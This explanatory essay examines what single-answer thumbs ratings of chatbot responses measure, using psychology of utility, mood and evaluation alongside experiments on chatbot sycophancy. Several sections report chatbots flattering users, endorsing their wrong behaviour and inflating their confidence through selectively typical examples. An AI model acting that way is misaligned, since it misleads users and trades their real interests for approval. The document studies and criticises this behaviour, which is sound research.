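# What a single-response thumbs rating on a chatbot answer actually measures

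## What does a thumbs vote record, and what might it stand for?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons next to their answers. A user casts a thumbs vote by pressing one of these icons. Each vote applies to a single answer and usually comes soon after the user has read it. Companies that build chatbots count these votes to compare models, and they sometimes train models on them.

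It is less clear what the votes measure. A user who presses thumbs up may mean that the answer was pleasant to read, that they would pick it over another, or that they expect it to do the job they had in mind. Psychologists call the quality that a questioner wants to measure the construct, as distinct from the answers people give. A thumbs vote has at least these three candidates for its construct. Presumably, all three would lead to the same vote much of the time. But they can lead to different votes on the same answer, and a developer who mistakes one for another will then misread the count.

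### The press and what companies keep of it

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's thumbs buttons as they were in May 2023. Pressing one opened a window with a free-text box and a few checkboxes, all optional, so a user could vote without giving a reason. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and concluded that the design encourages simple, frequent feedback about the model's performance and discourages discussion among users.

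"Frequent" is relative, though. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of use of Cider Chat, a coding assistant with thumbs buttons on every response, and reports votes on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. Most answers therefore get no vote, and a developer can learn very little from a missing one.

When users vote matters as much as how rarely they do. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot while the public was using it, reports that users often pass over early clarifying questions and react to the final, concrete answer, and that they typically give a thumbs up as the conversation ends. For many requests, this is too early to know whether the answer worked. A programmer may have run the suggested code by then, but someone who asked for a recipe has probably not cooked it, and someone who asked about a job application has certainly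 not heard back from the employer.

Anthropic's privacy policy describes a thumbs vote as a rating of one output, but the company stores the entire related conversation with it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may keep this material for up to five years and, after removing the link to the user's identity, may use it for research or training. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a vote on one response similarly allows the company to train on the whole conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether a vote measures a response or a conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Claude, treats thumbs feedback as applying to whole conversations, not individual responses. It also uses the standard summary figure, the positivity rate, which is the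 share of recorded thumbs votes that are thumbs up.

Developers use the votes to compare models and to train them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before a launch, the company runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the candidate model and others get the old one, and looks at the totals of thumbs up and thumbs down among other measures. Explaining the training use requires a few terms.

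In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People cannot rate every answer, so the developer usually trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements and uses its scores in place of theirs. Traditionally, the reward model learns from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same request and decides which is better. A thumbs vote rates a single answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) represents a signal of this kind as a function S(context, response) → {0, 1}, with 1 for positive feedback and 0 for negative. A human judgement stored in this way as a training target is called a reward label. The 1 or 0 does not record why the user voted.

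### Utility felt, remembered and chosen

The most useful terms for what might have moved the user come from outside computing. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish two meanings of "utility". Jeremy Bentham used the word in 1789 to mean pleasure and pain, which the paper calls experienced utility. Economists gradually came to use it for the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, which they infer from the person's choices. The paper calls this decision utility.

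Their opening illustration is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him a painful electric shock whenever he takes out the toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten. He is indifferent between the toasters, so they have equal decision utility for him, but their experienced utility is very different. An economist who observed only his choices would not learn about the shocks.

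Experienced utility can be instant or remembered. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, based on the person's report at the time or a physiological measure. Momentary affect, the first candidate for what a thumbs vote records, is close to instant utility. It is how pleasant or unpleasant the user feels while reading or voting. Remembered utility is the person's later overall evaluation of a past experience.

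The experiments that Kahneman and colleagues review suggest that people's memory of an experience is not a fair summary of its moments. Patients in a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and afterwards rated the procedure as a whole. The later rating correlated at 0.67 with the average of the worst moment and the final moments, but at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which varied a great deal. In another experiment, volunteers held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a second trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, but 69 per cent of the 32 participants chose to repeat it because they went by their memory of the trials, and the longer one had a milder ending.

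A thumbs vote seems safe from this sort of distortion because it comes so early, and this was an early argument for using it. DialPort, a web portal run from Carnegie Mellon University, let members of the public talk to dialogue systems built at several universities. Its page had thumbs icons for each turn and for the whole dialogue. *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) credited the idea to Young (2017) and explained that the portal collects the user's opinion during the interaction, without relying on memory after the dialogue ends. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), which describes a browser tool for donating chats to researchers, added that rating each response as it arrives is convenient because users need not go back over the conversation.

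This is a good argument against waiting until the end of a long dialogue, but a weaker argument that the vote captures instant utility, because a user reads for a minute or so and then judges the whole answer in retrospect. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues report, the film clips lasted only about 45 or 120 seconds, yet the average of the peak and the end predicted viewers' overall ratings well, with mean correlations of 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. A vote on a long answer might likewise depend on its harshest sentence and its last sentence. This extrapolates from film to prose, and Kahneman and colleagues warn that their episodes were short, that the subjects were passive, and that no episode mixed the pleasant with the unpleasant.

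In the DialPort argument, Eskenazi and colleagues held that an agent that opens with "How may I help you?" should close by asking "Have I helped you?", which is a question about results. Collecting the user's opinion immediately avoids one kind of memory error, but users often give that opinion before there are any results.

### From predicted pleasure to expected usefulness

The user can have an expectation at that point. Kahneman and colleagues use the term "predicted utility" for a person's beliefs about the experienced utility of an outcome, or roughly how much they think they will enjoy it. People do not seem to be good at predicting this. In *Predicting a changing taste*, Kahneman and Snell (1992) had subjects predict how their liking for a food (ice cream in a pilot study, plain yogurt in the main one) or a short piece of music would change over a week of daily exposure. People most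 often predicted that they would like it less, even when they ended up liking it more or disliking it less. There was little or no correlation between the changes individuals predicted and the changes they experienced.

Predicted utility is still a forecast of pleasure, which makes it too narrow for chatbots. People ask chatbots for help with tax forms, for example, and they don't judge that help by how much they enjoy filling in the form. A broader concept is a forecast of usefulness, meaning how far the user expects, when voting, that the answer will serve their purpose. If the purpose is enjoyment, as when someone asks for a joke, the two forecasts coincide. Often the purpose is something else, and a useful answer may lead to unpleasant work. Realised usefulness is how far the answer did serve the purpose once the user acted on it. When a study collects ratings of the same interaction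 before and after the outcome is known, the first is an immediate rating and the second is a hindsight rating. A thumbs vote is normally an immediate rating.

*Back to Bentham?* leaves room for this broader notion. Kahneman and colleagues wanted a standard by which to call the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake, so they defined total utility, built up from the moments. Write f(t) for the instant utility at time t of an experience that lasts from 0 to d. They assume that adding a neutral stretch changes nothing, that making any moment better never makes the whole worse, and that swapping one part for a better part improves the whole. Given some technical conditions, these axioms hold if and only if one can rank experiences by the integral

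∫₀ᵈ v(f(t)) dt,

where v is a non-decreasing function with v(0) = 0. More pain can then never improve the total. But they add a reservation: the analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion". Somebody has to decide first that feeling is what counts.

Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems in this theory's assumptions that one can value a stretch of time separately from what surrounds it and that it does not matter when a feeling occurs. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, asks when anyone could make that separate value judgement with confidence. The measure would have to cover everything a person feels at that moment. Someone at a party who is asked how happy they are may report only the happiness due to the party and leave out their worry about a medical test. The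 episode would also have to be independent of the rest of the person's life, so that moving it elsewhere would change nothing. Read could not think of an episode that meets this second condition. Even a perfect measure might miss what matters. Vincent van Gogh, at least the van Gogh of legend, might have preferred his life of struggle to a happier, unremarkable one. Read provisionally concludes that experienced utility may apply to very few cases, or even none.

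The damage is limited for thumbs votes, because we can ask whether a vote followed a feeling without adding up a user's pleasures over time. The point about comprehensiveness still applies, though. A user's mood when voting has causes other than the answer, and it is not obvious whether a vote that follows feeling would follow the whole mood or only the part the answer produced. A much milder version of the van Gogh case is also familiar to anyone who has asked for honest criticism.

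### The cover letter

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for comments on a draft cover letter. The chatbot replies bluntly that the first paragraph repeats the job advertisement, the claims about leadership have no examples, and the letter is twice as long as it should be. The user is stung, but would still choose this answer over a flattering one and expects it to improve the letter. If they rate the answer now, before revising anything, do they press thumbs up or thumbs down?

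| If the vote follows | Blunt list of faults | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary affect | Thumbs down | Thumbs up |
| Decision utility | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
| Forecast of usefulness | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |

The second row assumes that the user compares the two answers, although the buttons let them rate only one. The last two rows match because this user cares more about the letter than about their comfort, so they choose the answer they expect to be more useful. Another applicant, tired and a few hours from the deadline, might admit that the blunt list would improve the letter but still prefer the kind words. That person would give the blunt list a thumbs down if they voted by which answer they would choose, and a thumbs up if they voted by how useful they expected it to be.

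The developer sees only the vote. Each of the three judgements can be favourable or unfavourable, which gives eight possible combinations. If the user bases the vote on one of the three and the developer does not know which, a thumbs up rules out only the combination in which all three are unfavourable, and a thumbs down rules out only the one in which all three are favourable. The vote carries one bit, so the developer cannot narrow the possibilities further from the vote alone.

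Collecting more votes of the same kind does not show what the votes stand for. If a hundred users receive the blunt list of criticisms and sixty press thumbs up, all hundred may have felt hurt but expected the list to help, with sixty voting on its expected usefulness and forty on how it made them feel. Or all hundred may have voted on expected usefulness, and forty thought the criticisms were mistaken. The positivity rate is 60 per cent in both cases. In the first case, the developer might soften the tone but should leave the criticisms alone. In the second, the developer should check whether the criticisms are correct.

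*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a similar real case, a public website where researchers upload a paper and an AI reviewer returns critical comments, each with its own like and dislike buttons. Over thirteen weeks, users voted on 690 of 27,587 comments, with 407 likes and 283 dislikes, so people who receive criticism do not simply vote against it. A language model then sorted the dislikes by probable reason. It attributed 109 to the reviewer flagging a problem that was not there, and 63, or 22.3 per cent, to the researcher dismissing a correct comment.

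Those 63 are the closest cases to the stung applicant, but some may not be votes by feeling. Manual checks found that some of the points were arguably minor, so a dislike may have been a sober judgement that the comment was of no use. The reasons are also a model's guesses about anonymous people who gave none. Users could press a button to mark a comment as resolved, and did so for 41 per cent of the comments they disliked, against 24 per cent of those they liked. The paper suggests that some of them were using the button to dismiss the comment. Some may equally have fixed the fault and resented hearing about it, and the counts don't show which.

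## Does the vote record how the user feels at that moment?

If the vote records how the user feels at that moment, a thumbs up means that the user felt good while reading or voting, and a thumbs down means that they felt bad. Whatever changes the feeling should then change the vote, even when the information in the answer stays the same. A list of corrections should get more thumbs up in a warm tone than in a cold one, and more from cheerful users than from tired ones. Answers that praise the user should also get more thumbs up. Because feelings pass, some users should vote differently if they see the same answer again a week later.

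The claim that a vote records the user's feelings at that moment has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, users press the buttons to report how they feel, as shoppers do when they press a smiling face by the exit, so the vote measures those feelings. In the weak version, users try to judge the answer, but their feelings influence the judgement without their noticing. The vote then measures something else, such as expected usefulness, and feelings are a source of error. The two versions often predict the same votes. Two well-known psychological theories explain how the weak version could work.

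### How feelings get into judgements

When an interviewer asks someone how satisfied they are with their life, a thorough answer would have to cover work, health, family and much else. The person may instead notice how they feel while considering the question and treat that feeling as a summary of the evidence. This is the idea behind Schwarz's *Feelings as Information* (1989). The shortcut is often reasonable, because a bad feeling about something can be a sign that something is wrong with it. But it misleads people when the feeling has an unrelated cause that they have not noticed. The theory therefore predicts that people who notice the unrelated cause will stop relying on the feeling, even though they still have it.

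Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, tested this prediction in two experiments. In one, 61 undergraduates vividly described a recent happy or sad event and then judged their satisfaction with life. The researchers gave some of them another explanation for their mood. Schwarz and Clore later wrote that this design deliberately favoured rival theories, which hold that mood affects judgments through the thoughts that come with it. Describing a sad event brings back a sad memory as well as a sad feeling, and explaining the feeling another way does not remove the memory. Yet the sad descriptions no longer lowered satisfaction when students could blame their mood on something else.

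In the other, more famous experiment, a research assistant telephoned 84 University of Illinois students, either on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey spell or on two rainy days. She said nothing about the weather to some students, mentioned it casually to others, and told the rest that the researchers were interested in it. She then asked about their life satisfaction and, after that, their current mood. Students reported more satisfaction on sunny days than on rainy ones, but only when she had not mentioned the weather.

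Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, described a more general mechanism called attribute substitution. A person trying to judge one quality (the target attribute) instead judges another that comes to mind more easily (the heuristic attribute). Kahneman and Frederick expected this to happen when the target is hard to assess, a related attribute is easy to assess, and the person does not stop to correct the substitution. A thumbs vote seems to meet these conditions. A user can't easily know in advance whether a list of criticisms will improve a cover letter, but feels the sting of reading it immediately, and voting with a single click gives them little reason to reflect.

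Feelings as information is the case in which the heuristic attribute, the one users judge in place of usefulness, is a feeling. Users could also substitute other attributes, such as the answer's length, its confident tone or its agreement with what they already believed. Someone who votes for an answer because it looks thorough is taking a shortcut but not voting by feeling. So evidence that users take shortcuts does not by itself support the view that the vote records how they feel.

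### Has the weather result replicated?

Studies with large samples have found little or no effect of weather on life satisfaction. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) reviews two of them. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey and found an effect of roughly zero. Lucas and Lawless found no effect among a million people in the United States, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season or that differed from the days just before.

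The original effect, 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, was also implausibly large. Simonsohn notes that the gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed is about 1.5. With two kinds of weather and three ways of handling the subject, the study's 84 participants make only about 14 per combination, few enough for chance to produce a large difference. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, observed that studies have mostly failed to detect any effect of weather on mood, which the original explanation depends on.

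One possible defence is that the Australians had answered many other questions before the one about life satisfaction, so they might already have attributed their mood to something else. Simonsohn replies that the Illinois students had also experienced the day's weather for hours before they were telephoned, and had presumably judged many other things by then. Schwarz made a better objection in an email to Simonsohn, which was that the 1983 experiment was about the misattribution of mood and the large surveys did not measure mood. The surveys also did not mention the weather to some respondents and not to others. They therefore give strong reason to doubt that the weather changes how satisfied people say they are, but they leave the theory of feelings as information largely untested. Simonsohn agrees that the theory could still be true.

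But it loses its best-known demonstration, and some of the surrounding evidence is disputed. *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"* calls the evidence in that chapter weak and selectively cited. It also says the chapter strongly influenced Kahneman's view of life-satisfaction judgements. If it did, Kahneman's later support for such shortcuts is not fully independent of Schwarz's.

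Rain is a minor concern for thumbs votes because an answer that praises or criticises the user affects their feelings far more directly. Researchers have tested such answers on several thousand people.

### How people rate flattering answers

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates users too readily, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on sycophancy with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined being in an interpersonal dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a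 chatbot over eight turns.

Participants rated response quality on a seven-point scale. Endorsing replies scored 0.64 and 0.90 points higher in the imagined disputes and 0.46 points higher in the live conversations, or roughly 9 to 15 per cent. But the same replies made people less willing to apologise or make amends.

This is what the affect reading predicts for flattery, but the replies differed in substance as well as pleasantness, since one told participants they were right and the other told them they were wrong. One of the experiments, with 804 participants, tested the affect reading better by holding the substance fixed and varying the tone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in the preprint that they had a language model rewrite each reply in the casual, intimate voice of a close friend. In the published analysis, the warmer voice had no significant main effect on rated quality,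 on trust or on willingness to use the model again.

That is a problem for the simplest affect reading, on which warmth alone should earn votes. The reading can still be defended. The participants were imagining someone else's quarrel, so a friendly tone may have meant little to them, and some people may find intimacy from a machine off-putting. Being told that you were right may also feel good in any tone, which would make the verdict the main source of feeling. But in that case an experimenter cannot vary the feeling without also varying what the answer claims, and the ratings cannot show which of the two mattered.

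In another experiment in the same paper, 801 participants rated the same reply, some believing that a person had written it and others that an AI system had. The reply scored 0.64 points higher for quality among those who believed a person had written it. So ratings of the same text can vary a good deal, but it isn't clear that feelings caused the difference here, because participants may have thought that people give better advice about quarrels.

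In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed the disagreeing chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and they had no neutral condition. The gap in ratings could therefore come from users' dislike of being told off, even if they had no special liking for flattery.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, give that explanation some support. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model: an ordinary one, one instructed to be objective, and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, although it was also instructed to stay respectful. They rated neither sycophantic version higher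 than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

This may be because ordinary chatbots are already agreeable. On three sets of test questions, Naveed and Fain's unmodified model gave the answer matching the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. Users may give lower ratings to a chatbot that affirms them less than this, but hardly notice if it affirms them more. If votes behave like these ratings, making an agreeable model more flattering may change its positivity rate little, while making it blunter may lower the rate. But Naveed and Fain could not tell whether tone or readiness to disagree lowered the ratings, because their instructions changed both.

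### Felt better or judged better?

Unlike the applicant in the cover-letter example, who recognised the flattery, another applicant may believe the chatbot when it says their letter is excellent. This person may press thumbs up because they think the assessment is correct. They probably also feel pleased, but the pleasure need not have influenced the vote.

Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have been in this position. They often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, participants in the other condition described their models this way about as often.

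Nor does this mistake require wishful thinking. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a perfectly rational user who holds a hypothesis h\* and receives examples from a chatbot. By Bayes' rule, each example d changes the odds of h\* against a rival hypothesis h as follows:

new odds = old odds × p(d | h\*) / p(d | h).

The chatbot picks examples that would be typical if h\* were true, but the user assumes they come from the world. Such examples are, on average, more probable under h\* than under the rival, so the ratio tends to exceed 1 and the user becomes increasingly confident without learning anything about the world. Batista and Griffiths also had people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Among those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5 per cent discovered it, nearly five times the rate among those who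 talked to an unmodified GPT model. A user misled in this way would approve of an agreeing answer because it seemed correct.

Other results support the view that the vote records how the user feels. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. A second step removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers. After discussing a personal problem with one of the two chatbots, 391 participants rated four kinds of support. The table gives the sycophantic chatbot's advantage in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

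| Kind of support | Advantage of the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.73 |
| Emotional (understanding, care) | 0.54 |
| Certainty (confidence about next steps) | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | 0.07, not statistically significant |

People did not rate the flattering chatbot detectably higher when asked specifically about advice. In another of the paper's studies, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the rest to say they chose their chatbot because it understood them best, but no more likely to say they chose it because it gave the most useful advice.

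Even this does not cleanly separate feeling from judgement. Feeling understood is pleasant, but it is also partly a belief that the chatbot understands your situation, and advice is usually better when the adviser understands it. In the paper's three-week study of 1,364 people, those with the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling better after their conversations, found them more helpful and had stronger intentions to follow the advice. A user who experiences all of these at once cannot use a thumbs button to report one without the others.

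None of these experiments tested whether favourable ratings fade, because none asked people to rate the same answer again after the feeling had passed. In the three-week study, participants' sense of being understood grew over the sessions while their other ratings stayed flat or declined slightly, but each rating was of a new conversation.

### A warning label as a test of misattribution

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles the telephone calls in which the research assistant mentioned the weather. All 2,610 participants discussed a personal conflict with the same sycophantic chatbot, and only the banner above the conversation differed. Participants saw either no banner, a notice that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that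 warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

If people were using their warm feelings as information about the chatbot, warning them that those feelings had an unreliable source should lower their opinion of it without weakening the feelings. The results fit this fairly well. Both warnings lowered trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the warning and the kind of trust. The longer warning also lowered the rated quality of the responses, by 0.14 standard deviations. Neither warning reduced how understood, validated and cared for people felt.

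The analogy with the weather is imperfect because a chatbot's habit of agreeing with everyone is directly relevant to whether its advice is good, whereas rain is irrelevant to whether someone's life is going well. Even a person who ignored their feelings and approved of the answer only because they thought it was correct would have reason to trust it less after reading the banner. And since all participants used a sycophantic chatbot, the experiment does not show whether the same warning would have lowered ratings of a frank one.

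The effects were also small. The drop in rated quality fell just short of 0.15 standard deviations, which Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The warnings also didn't reliably change how right people thought they had been in the conflict. So if good feelings inflate ratings of flattering answers, telling users about the flattery does little to reduce that effect.

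### Annoyed users and the Viola result

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' posts about ChatGPT, found that flattery comforted some users and irritated others. One user complained, "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation." About 1.3 per cent of the discussions raised a problem with trust.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) likewise suggests that sycophancy does not consistently raise or lower ratings. Participants easily distinguished highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones, with a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. But the correlations of perceived information quality with sycophancy, or with particular facets of it, ranged from −0.33 to 0.26.

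These results suggest that flattery doesn't reliably earn approval. Votes could still record how users feel, because a user who presses thumbs down out of irritation at flattery is also voting by feeling. To test properly whether votes record feelings, researchers need a measure of feeling that is separate from the rating.

*Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) describes an older voice chatbot that the public could talk to through Amazon's Alexa and rate when the conversation ended. For the last 12 days of the competition's semi-finals, Amazon's software also scored the user's voice on each turn for satisfaction with Alexa, activation (the intensity of the emotion) and valence (how positive or negative it was). Cho and colleagues averaged each score over the conversation and found no correlation with the ratings. They also tried the highest and lowest scores, in case users remembered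 one very good or very bad turn, and the scores from only the last one to three turns, in case users rated by how they felt at the end. Similar summaries predicted people's ratings in the film-clip and colonoscopy studies, but here they did no better than the average.

If users simply reported their mood when they rated, and the software could hear that mood, the scores and the ratings should have been related. The second condition is doubtful, though. The scores were a machine's guesses from short spoken phrases, and random error in two measures makes the correlation between them look smaller than it is:

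observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other),

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Suppose that mood and rating truly correlate at 0.4, that the voice scores have a reliability of 0.3 and that the ratings have one of 0.5. These are invented figures, but they would give an observed correlation of only about 0.15, which is easy to miss on a scatter plot. Cho and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and add that the system was mostly stable during those 12 days, so users' experiences may have varied too little for the software to pick up. The ratings were hard to predict from other things as well. Response time, for instance, showed no noticeable relationship with them as long as replies arrived reasonably quickly.

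The ratings also covered whole conversations. Someone could laugh at one reply, lose interest over the next ten and give the conversation a middling score, even though a thumbs vote on the funny reply might have reflected their amusement. The Viola result is some evidence against a close link between a user's audible mood and their rating of a whole conversation. It is much weaker evidence about whether a vote cast right after reading one typed answer reflects the user's brief pleasure or annoyance.

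## In what sense is the vote a choice?

A user who presses thumbs up has chosen to vote, which is different from choosing one answer over another. Economists treat a purchase as evidence of what a person wants, but a vote reveals an answer's decision utility, meaning its weight in the user's choices, only if the user is choosing between answers.

A thumbs rating usually judges an answer the user already has, rather than choosing between answers. A job applicant who receives a blunt list of faults keeps the list whichever icon they press, and pressing thumbs down does not produce a kinder reply. The rating is more like a comment card filled in after a meal than an order from the menu. A diner who orders the fish gives up the lamb, but filling in the card takes only a minute, and they may complain about the fish even though they would order it again.

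### The standard that the user has to supply

A vote can still resemble a choice between answers if the user compares the answer with something that is not on the screen. This might be a better answer they can imagine, the answers they have had before, or whatever they had been led to expect. The simplest way to write this is as a threshold rule:

thumbs up if v(answer) > c, and thumbs down if v(answer) < c,

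where v(answer) is the decision utility of the answer for this user and c is the user's personal standard.

Suppose Ana and Ben get the same answer and both value it at 6 out of 10. Ana used a much weaker chatbot until last month, so her standard is 4. Ben uses a better one at work, so his is 8. Ana presses thumbs up and Ben presses thumbs down. If Ana valued the answer at only 5 and Ben valued it at 7, their votes would be the same as before, even though Ben would value the answer more than Ana did.

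Standards also change over time. If a chatbot's answers improve by one point and its users come to expect one point more, the positivity rate stays the same. An A/B test avoids much of this problem, because random assignment should give both models users with similar standards. But the threshold rule still discards how far an answer fell above or below the standard. Suppose every user has a standard of 5. Model A's answers are all worth 6, while Model B's are worth 10 on six requests out of ten and 4 on the other four. If everyone votes, Model A has a positivity rate of 100 per cent and Model B has one of 60 per cent. Yet users who saw both answers to each request would choose Model B's six times out of ten, and its answers are worth 7.6 on average. Perfectly consistent users can produce both results, because they vote by comparing an answer with their standard rather than with the other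 model's answer.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports a test of whether people judge single items this way. In it, 294 students rated an imaginary applicant's potential to succeed in college, from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score for the applicant, from an unfamiliar exam. The researchers varied the score and what they told students about the exam.

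| What the students knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew only the average nearly followed a threshold rule. Their ratings jumped between 1,200 and 1,300 but changed little below or above that range. Those who knew nothing about the distribution gave every score about the same rating. A user who asks a chatbot about something entirely new to them may also have hardly any standard for rating the answer.

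People often judge an item against others in its category. In another experiment that Hsee and colleagues review, students imagined a graduation gift. Those who imagined a $45 scarf from a shop whose scarves cost $5 to $50 judged the giver to be more generous than those who imagined a $55 coat from a shop whose coats cost $50 to $500. A chatbot user who judges each answer against others of its kind might likewise press thumbs up for a good limerick and thumbs down for mediocre tax advice, even if they value the tax advice much more. If so, a developer can't learn which kind of answer users value more by comparing positivity rates across topics.

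The user might also judge the answer against the best one they think was possible. A formal version of this idea comes from research in which people compare short stretches of an artificial agent's behaviour, such as a vehicle collecting coins on a grid. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe a regret model, in which people judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best available decisions. They cite earlier work in which this model fitted people's preferences better than the more common assumption that people judge behaviour by the total reward the agent collects.

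For a chatbot, let v\* be the value of the best achievable answer to a request. The regret for an answer is then v\* − v(answer). If users press thumbs up whenever the regret is below some tolerance t, they are following the threshold rule with c = v\* − t. Their standard then changes with every request. A passable answer to an easy question may get a thumbs down, while a less valuable answer to a very hard question may get a thumbs up. In a pairwise comparison this makes no difference, because v\* is the same for two answers to the same request and cancels out:

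(v\* − v(B)) − (v\* − v(A)) = v(A) − v(B).

With only one answer, v\* does not cancel, so the vote partly reflects how well the user thinks anyone could have answered.

### Rating one option and choosing between two

In these examples, the user values an answer equally whether or not an alternative is visible, but psychologists have found that seeing an alternative can change how people value an option. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates (joint evaluation) and others saw just one (separate evaluation). All of them said how much salary they would pay each candidate they saw.

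Students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with high grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with high grades. The experienced candidate's lead among students who saw both could have been chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two conditions was highly significant.

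Hsee argues that some qualities are hard to evaluate alone. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade average, but they had little idea whether 70 KY programs was a lot until they saw a candidate with 10. He tested this explanation with two CD players. One had better sound, measured by an unfamiliar percentage, and the other held more discs. Students who saw both players would pay more for the one with better sound, while those who saw only one would pay more for the one that held more discs. When Hsee told students the range of sound scores on the market, they would pay more for the player with better sound in both conditions.

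Some qualities of a chatbot answer are also easier than others to judge without a comparison. A user who asks about a medicine's side effects can tell whether the answer is polite and well organised. They are less likely to notice that it lists only four of the ten side effects, although this would be obvious next to a complete list. If Hsee's explanation applies to chatbot answers, users should give more weight to polish and less to completeness in thumbs votes than in pairwise comparisons.

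When people evaluate options separately, they can even favour one that is worse in every respect that matters. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Similarly, a short answer with six good suggestions might get more thumbs up than a longer one with the same six, two more good ones and a silly one. Marking down the longer answer may be reasonable, though, because users may not recognise a bad suggestion before acting on it, whereas they can simply throw away a broken saucer.

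Chatbot users also have more to compare an answer with than Hsee's participants did. Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, because someone who sees options one after another may remember the earlier ones. A user who has asked for three versions of the same paragraph can compare the third with the first two. A new user's first vote is much closer to pure separate evaluation.

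Thumbs votes and pairwise comparisons also ask for different kinds of response, and this alone may reverse a ranking. In the best-known example, which Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971, people considered two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a larger prize. They often chose the likelier win but set a higher minimum selling price on the bet with the larger prize. According to the standard explanation, naming a price makes people give more weight to amounts of money. An approval button might similarly draw attention to qualities people associate with approval, such as good manners, though this is a guess.

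Two experiments in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* suggest that part of the betting result may come from whether people see the bets together or apart. Whether choosing or pricing, people favoured the riskier bets when they evaluated them separately and the safer ones when they evaluated them jointly. If so, showing users a second answer might matter more than replacing the thumbs with another scale.

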